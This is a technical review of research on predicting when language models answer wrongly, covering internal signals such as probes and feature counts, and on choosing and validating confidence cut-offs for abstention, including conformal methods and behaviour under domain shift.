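Some internal signals are available before the model has written anything. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders to count the features active while a model read a prompt. In a small model trained only on children's stories without typos, the count rose almost in a straight line as they added typos. With a typo in every word, nearly 30% more features were active. In Llama 3.1 8B, the count also rose with typos, and accuracy on MMLU fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words in the questions contained a typo.

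The count may change too slowly to mark a sharp drop. GPT-4o mini lost 7 percentage points of accuracy when 5% of the words had typos, and only 6 more when 75% did. OpenAI doesn't give researchers access to the model's internal activity, but if its feature count also rises in a straight line, the count would barely have moved at 5%, where more than half of the loss had already occurred. The count also measures how unusual the input is, so it may not rise for a question in ordinary words that the model gets wrong.

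Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, predict failures without running the questions concerned. A model represents concepts as directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions have to lie close together. If a question needs two such concepts at once, they may interfere with each other. For a question that involves *n* directions, the researchers define the interference as

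$$\text{CI} = \max_i \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j \neq i} |\cos \theta_{ij}|$$

where *θ<sub>ij</sub>* is the angle between directions *i* and *j*. With two directions this is half the cosine of the angle, ignoring its sign. It is 0 at 90 degrees, 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.47 at 20 degrees.

One test used questions that combine two facts, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*, and included only those where the model knew both parts. The researchers gave the model each part separately ("author of *1984*" and "birth year of George Orwell"), recorded its internal activity for each, and used the angle between the two recordings to measure interference. Groups of questions with more interference had lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.86 for Llama 3.2 3B. Results for two larger models were similar.

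In another test, the researchers predicted which facts a model would fail to recall in a foreign language by comparing its activity on the English question with its activity on general text in that language. The predictions beat a simple baseline in every language for two Llama models, and in every language except Chinese for a Qwen model.

The correlation across groups overstates the method's precision for single questions, because grouping averages out the differences between them. The method also needs some test results, a tenth of the data in this study, to choose which layer of the model to read. It is most useful to developers deciding where to test. The angle depends on the combination of concepts, not on the answer, so it can suggest that a question is risky but can't show that a particular answer is wrong.

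### What probes detect

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right from its hidden states, the numbers that make up the model's internal activity. Researchers train it on answers they have already marked right or wrong. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that probes mainly detect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether the answer is true.

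The researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about people's parents, spouses and birth dates. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its prediction changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error *associated*. They give the example of a model saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city that often appears in texts about him. They called the remaining errors *unassociated*, meaning that the name had little influence on the answer. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

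The table shows how well different signals separated Llama's correct answers from each type of error, by AUROC:

| Signal | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token of the question | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia views of the person's page | 0.87 | 0.48 |

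Page views contain no information about the model's answer, yet they worked nearly as well as the probes at detecting unassociated errors. Much of the probes' success may therefore come from detecting that a person is obscure. On associated errors, page views and token probability were no better than guessing, and the probes were only moderately better.

This is partly due to how Cheang and colleagues defined the two types. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does, so associated errors resemble correct answers by definition. They acknowledge this, but they also found the resemblance when they disturbed parts of the model that they had not used to define the types.

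Chauhan's study also tested a probe trained on Llama's answers to trivia questions. The probe's AUROC was 0.72 on similar questions, but on the unanswerable ones it was only 0.44 at the final layer and 0.63 at an earlier layer. The model may therefore contain some information about whether a question is answerable that doesn't affect its output, but the evidence is weak because the set contained only 36 acceptable answers.

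### Why errors about familiar subjects are hardest to catch

Different signals help with different kinds of drop. Token probability, agreement between repeated answers and probes all respond when a subject is obscure, so they should register much of the decline on rare facts. For events after the training cut-off, comparison with a newer model is more promising, because a model can give the same outdated answer every time. Feature counts suit drops caused by unusual wording, and the angles between concepts suit those caused by new combinations of known facts. None of these studies tracked a signal through a sharp drop in reliability as tasks got longer. Agreement should fall in such a drop if the errors vary between attempts, but not if the model keeps making the same mistake.

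Most of these signals can fail to detect errors about familiar subjects because the same process produces both those errors and correct answers. A strong association between a name and a wrong answer can produce a high token probability, the same reply on each attempt and hidden states that resemble those seen during recall. Other models may have learned the association from the same web pages and may give the same wrong answer.

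Cheang and colleagues also trained Llama to decline questions, using questions on which it had made unassociated errors as examples of what to decline. It then declined 82% of new questions of this kind but only 28% of those on which it had made associated errors, about the same rate as for questions it had originally answered correctly (29.5%).

This matters most for popular subjects. In the most-viewed group of people, 52% of Llama's original answers were correct, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors. If the same refusal rates apply within this group, then for every 100 questions, the trained model would decline to answer about 28 of the 34 that led to unassociated errors, but only 4 of the 14 that led to associated ones. Associated errors would then rise from 29% of all errors to 62% of the remaining errors. This kind of filter makes the model more accurate, but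 most of the errors it misses are about subjects the model appears to have learned about.

Asking related questions might expose some of these errors. A model that gives Obama's birthplace as Chicago may also give his birth state as Hawaii, and the contradiction would reveal the error without an answer key. Xu and colleagues' main tests don't show how often this would work, because they excluded facts the models got wrong. Cheang and colleagues recommend checking answers against an outside source, which doesn't depend on the model's associations.

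## Choosing a confidence cut-off for answering

A model with a confidence cut-off answers only when its confidence score is high enough. If the score were calibrated, developers could calculate the best cut-off from the penalty for a wrong answer. Real scores are often poorly calibrated, so developers have to test each cut-off on questions with known answers. A sharp drop in accuracy makes the choice harder, because a small mistake in the cut-off can greatly increase the error rate.

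### The risk-coverage curve

Let *C* be the model's confidence and *t* the cut-off. The coverage *φ* and the error rate among answered questions *R*, also known as the selective risk, are

$$\phi(t) = P(C \ge t), \qquad R(t) = P(\text{wrong} \mid C \ge t)$$

The *risk-coverage curve* plots the error rate on answered questions, *R*, against the fraction of questions answered, *φ*, as the cut-off falls. If confidence is a good guide to accuracy, the curve starts low and rises as the system answers more questions. If confidence contains no information about accuracy, the curve is flat at the model's overall error rate.

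Suppose that a model has confidence above 0.8 on 60% of questions and answers 95% of these correctly. On another 10% of questions, its confidence is between 0.7 and 0.8. A calibrated model would get about 75% of this second group right, and lowering the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.7 would raise the error rate from 5% to about 8%. If the model gets only 40% of the group right, the error rate rises to about 13%, and for every 100 questions the system gives six more wrong answers and four more right ones.

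The slope of the curve shows how quickly this happens. If *e* is the error rate of answers exactly at the cut-off, then

$$\frac{dR}{d\phi} = \frac{e - R}{\phi}$$

Lowering the confidence cut-off slightly from 0.8 adds about 0.9 percentage points to the error rate for each extra percentage point of coverage if the newly included answers are 40% accurate, but only 0.3 points if they are 75% accurate.

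A cut-off at the edge of a drop in accuracy can also let through more errors if the drop moves to a higher confidence. Suppose that 5% of all questions have a confidence between 0.8 and 0.85, and that accuracy on these falls from 95% to 40%. The error rate at a cut-off of 0.8 then rises from 5% to 9.6%, although the model's confidence has not changed. A cut-off of 0.85 would have kept the error rate at 5% but reduced coverage by five percentage points. It is therefore safer to set the cut-off some distance above a sharp bend in the curve.

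### Cut-offs tested on 20 models

In *Screen Before You Interpret*, Cacioli (2026) tested how well 20 models could identify their own correct answers. After answering each question, a model chose whether to keep or withdraw its answer and whether to bet on being right. In the first version of the study, from April, Cacioli reported that DeepSeek-R1 was 85% accurate across all questions but only 11% accurate on the tenth of its answers with the highest confidence, so selecting its least confident answers would be more reliable than selecting its most confident ones.

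Cacioli withdrew this result in November because it came from a scoring error. R1 had declined to answer 71 of the 72 free-text questions. The testing software recorded each refusal as "keep" and "bet", the highest level of confidence, and then marked it as wrong. These 71 false errors and six real ones account for the entire reported error rate of 14.7% (77 of 524).

The corrected analysis uses only the 452 questions with two options. R1's accuracy stays near 98% whatever the coverage. R1 withdrew all six of its wrong answers and 95% of its correct ones, so a system that followed its decisions would make no mistakes but would answer only 24 questions, about 5% of the total. Six wrong answers are too few to show whether R1's withdrawals depended on correctness.

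For Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy rose from 92.9% on all questions to 96.9% on the half with the highest confidence, so the error rate fell by more than half. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy rose only from 94.7% to 95.0%, because the model kept 23 of its 24 wrong answers. Two yes-or-no questions give only four levels of confidence, so these results give only a rough curve.

A percentage allows finer cut-offs, but most models use little of the scale. Cacioli also analysed 33 models' stated confidence on 1,500 MMLU questions, and the median model gave 90% or more on 91% of them. A cut-off of 50% would have let 24 of the 33 models answer nearly all the questions they got wrong. Cut-offs between 90% and 95% separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance for most models, though sometimes only slightly.

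A model's results with one type of confidence don't predict its results with another. R1's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.77 on MMLU, but its decisions to keep or withdraw answers were useless as a filter. Developers therefore have to choose a cut-off using the same prompt and type of confidence as the finished system.

### How many test answers a cut-off needs

A short test can't establish a low error rate, even if the model makes no mistakes. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of *n* correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For *p* = 5%, this chance drops below 5% at *n* = 59, so it takes 59 answers without an error to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 5%. With one error, it takes 93 answers, and with two, it takes 124. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 answers without an error.

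Only answers with confidence above the cut-off count towards the test. If the system answers a tenth of all questions, the tester needs about 590 questions with known answers to get 59 that count.

The general form of this calculation is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For *k* errors in *n* answers, it is the value of *p* that solves

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = \delta$$

where *δ* is the accepted risk that the true error rate is higher than the bound. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, used this bound to choose cut-offs with an error limit of 10% and *δ* = 5%. With 25 test questions, no cut-off could pass, because even 25 correct answers give a bound of 11.3%. Llama 3.1 8B could answer 28% of science questions with a cut-off based on 50 test questions, and 70% with one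 based on 500.

Stricter error limits can stop a system from answering at all. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied models that choose from a list of options. In most runs, several of its rules for choosing a cut-off could not establish that any cut-off met a 5% error limit. With 60 to 350 test answers above each candidate cut-off, the observed error rate would have had to be below about 2% or 3% to establish this.

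Trying many cut-offs also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Salem and colleagues tried 100 and took the most permissive one that passed. On new questions of the same kind, the error rate exceeded 10% in 9% to 11% of trials, about twice as often as intended. They attribute this to the small number of test questions, but the search and noise in the new questions probably contributed too. Saeed and colleagues started with the strictest cut-off and stopped at the first failure. With this order, they can accept a cut-off that is too permissive only if the first such cut-off passes by luck, and they capped that chance at 10%.

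### Conformal abstention

Conformal methods give guarantees that don't depend on the score being calibrated. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, let the user choose what share of questions the system should answer, and then derive a bound on how often the answers are right. The method has three steps:

1. Collect *n* questions with known answers, known as the calibration set. Have the model answer them, and compute an uncertainty score for each answer.
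2. Choose the share of questions to answer, 1 − *α*. Sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the one in position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off.
3. Answer a new question only if its uncertainty score is no higher than the cut-off.

The method assumes that the new question is *exchangeable* with the calibration questions, meaning that it could equally well have been one of them. Its score is then equally likely to have any rank among the *n* + 1 scores, so the chance that the system answers is between 1 − *α* and 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1).

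The bound on correctness follows from Bayes' rule. If *c* of the *n* calibration answers are correct, and about 1 − *β* of the correct ones pass the cut-off, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{answered}) \ge \frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}} \cdot \frac{c}{n}$$

Suppose the model gets 600 of 999 calibration questions right and the user wants it to answer half of all questions. The cut-off is then the 500th lowest confidence score. If 420 of the 500 answers at or above the cut-off are correct, the formula gives a bound of 84%.

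But 84% is just the share of correct answers in the calibration set, 420 out of 500. The derivation treats this share, *c*/*n*, as the model's true accuracy when it is only an estimate, so the bound leaves no margin for an unusually easy calibration set. The Clopper–Pearson method includes such a margin, and for the same data it would guarantee only about 81% with 95% confidence.

Xu and colleagues' bound at least concerns the right quantity, the error rate among the answers given. An earlier version of conformal abstention limited the chance of a wrong answer across all questions, counting refusals as harmless. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that the two measures differ. A system that answers 20% of questions and gets a quarter of those answers wrong would meet a 5% limit on the earlier measure, because only 5% of all questions get a wrong answer.

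The bound holds for any uncertainty score, but a better score rejects fewer correct answers. Xu and colleagues built theirs from the model's internal activity. It measures how much the layers thought to store facts contribute to an answer, how much they change the direction of the model's internal representation, and whether the result resembles those for earlier correct answers. For Gemma 3 4B, this score had an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.86 on six sets of questions. It beat eight existing scores on every set, though by only 0.01 on one set.

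With this score, 75.0% of the answers given were correct on average, the best result of any score tested. One answer in four was still wrong, so a guarantee does not ensure high accuracy. The models had 3 to 8 billion parameters. The method requires access to a model's internal activity. The exchangeability assumption held because the calibration and test questions came from the same collections.

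### Two cut-offs for models seen only through their outputs

*Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs only the question, the answer and the answer's token probability. It uses two cut-offs to divide answers into those the model knows, partly knows and doesn't know.

Each training question gets a target score based on the probability *p* that the model gives its answer. The target is *p* if the answer is right and 1 − *p* if it is wrong, so an answer with a probability of 95% gets 0.95 if right and 0.05 if wrong. High targets indicate confident correct answers, low targets indicate confident errors, and middling ones indicate doubt. A small neural network learns to predict the target without seeing the correct answer, and a search then finds the two cut-offs that best separate the three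 groups in the training data. The upper cut-offs were between 0.70 and 0.79, and the lower ones between 0.28 and 0.36.

Sheng and colleagues tested three models on Chinese medical and financial questions. For ByteDance's Doubao-flash on the financial questions, the groups were as follows:

| Predicted score | Share of questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 or more | 75% | 91% |
| Between 0.30 and 0.79 | 16% | 49% |
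| 0.30 or less | 9% | 63% |

The upper cut-off is useful because answering only the first group raises accuracy from 82% to 91%. The lower cut-off fails because answers below it were right more often than those in the middle group. A system that rejected them would discard 146 correct answers to avoid 86 wrong ones. In the other five combinations of model and subject, 41% to 68% of answers below the lower cut-off were correct. These figures are less reliable because the published percentages imply different totals of correct answers depending on how one groups the questions.

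As expected, the lower group was the hardest to identify, because it is meant to contain confident errors, which most confidence signals miss. Training data was also scarce because the models gave few such answers. For models whose token probabilities are unavailable, Sheng and colleagues use the model's stated confidence. This version classified answers somewhat less well in five of the six combinations.

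### What moves the edge

All these cut-offs depend on new questions resembling the ones used to set them. Salem and colleagues showed that even a harder mix of the same questions can make a cut-off fail. They set it on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. The error rate of Qwen3 4B exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. They had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which made this result more likely. When they used another model's confidence, the figure was still 31%.

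Setting a separate cut-off for each level of difficulty reduced these figures to 0% and 2%. If the error rate is below 10% within every group, the overall rate stays below 10% when the mix of groups changes, though a new kind of question could push it higher.

A cut-off can fail much more badly on new subjects. Saeed and colleagues trained a small Qwen model with 600 million parameters on news, film reviews and general questions, then tested it on sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories and financial tweets into 20. Even among the 5% of answers with the highest confidence, between 30% and 60% were wrong. If a model is unreliable at every level of confidence, no cut-off can bring its error rate down to 10%.

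*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model picking out names in financial text. On text like the training data, answering only the 40% of sentences with the highest confidence cut the share of answered sentences containing an error from 34.3% to below 2%. On the least similar text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and no signal could separate out a usefully large set of reliable ones.

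In Saeed and colleagues' tests of nine kinds of change, the results depended heavily on the score used. With a cut-off on the probability of the chosen option, the small model exceeded a 10% limit in 15 of 27 tests. With a learned score that also used the number of options and the gap between the top two, it exceeded the limit in 5. Yet when the researchers removed the correct option, leaving only wrong answers, the system with the learned score still answered 64% of the questions with the small model and 83% with a larger model of 4 billion parameters.

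A cut-off sometimes carries over to new material. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) reports that cut-offs set on one benchmark of long factual answers kept error rates broadly in line with the targets on another. This is probably because the two benchmarks test similar skills. A transferred cut-off can also be too strict. When Salem and colleagues applied cut-offs from a difficult set of exam questions to easier science questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 29% of them, and two other models answered none.

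Changing the prompt can have as much effect as changing the subject. With Salem and colleagues' standard prompt, Qwen3 4B answered 87% of the science questions with an error rate of 7.3%. With a more formal prompt and the same cut-off, the error rate was 7.8%. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, it rose to 20.3%, even though the model answered only 67% of the questions. A new cut-off, set with the reasoning prompt, reduced the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions.

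New model versions can change both accuracy and confidence. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, compared successive models on the same MMLU questions. Claude Opus 4.1 answered 80 of them wrongly with at least 70% confidence. Claude Opus 4.5 got 35% of these right. Average confidence fell from 89% for the older model to 81% for the newer one on the questions that Opus 4.5 still got wrong, and from 86% to 78% on those it got right. Keeping an 80% cut-off from the older model could therefore reject many of the newer model's correct answers.

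Google's Gemma 4 31B corrected 83% of the confident errors that Gemma 3 27B had made, but its average confidence was 91% on the questions that only the older model answered correctly. A cut-off of 80% would let most of these new errors through. Cacioli did not test whether a cut-off chosen for one version works for the next, but these differences are large enough that a developer should set a new one after each update.
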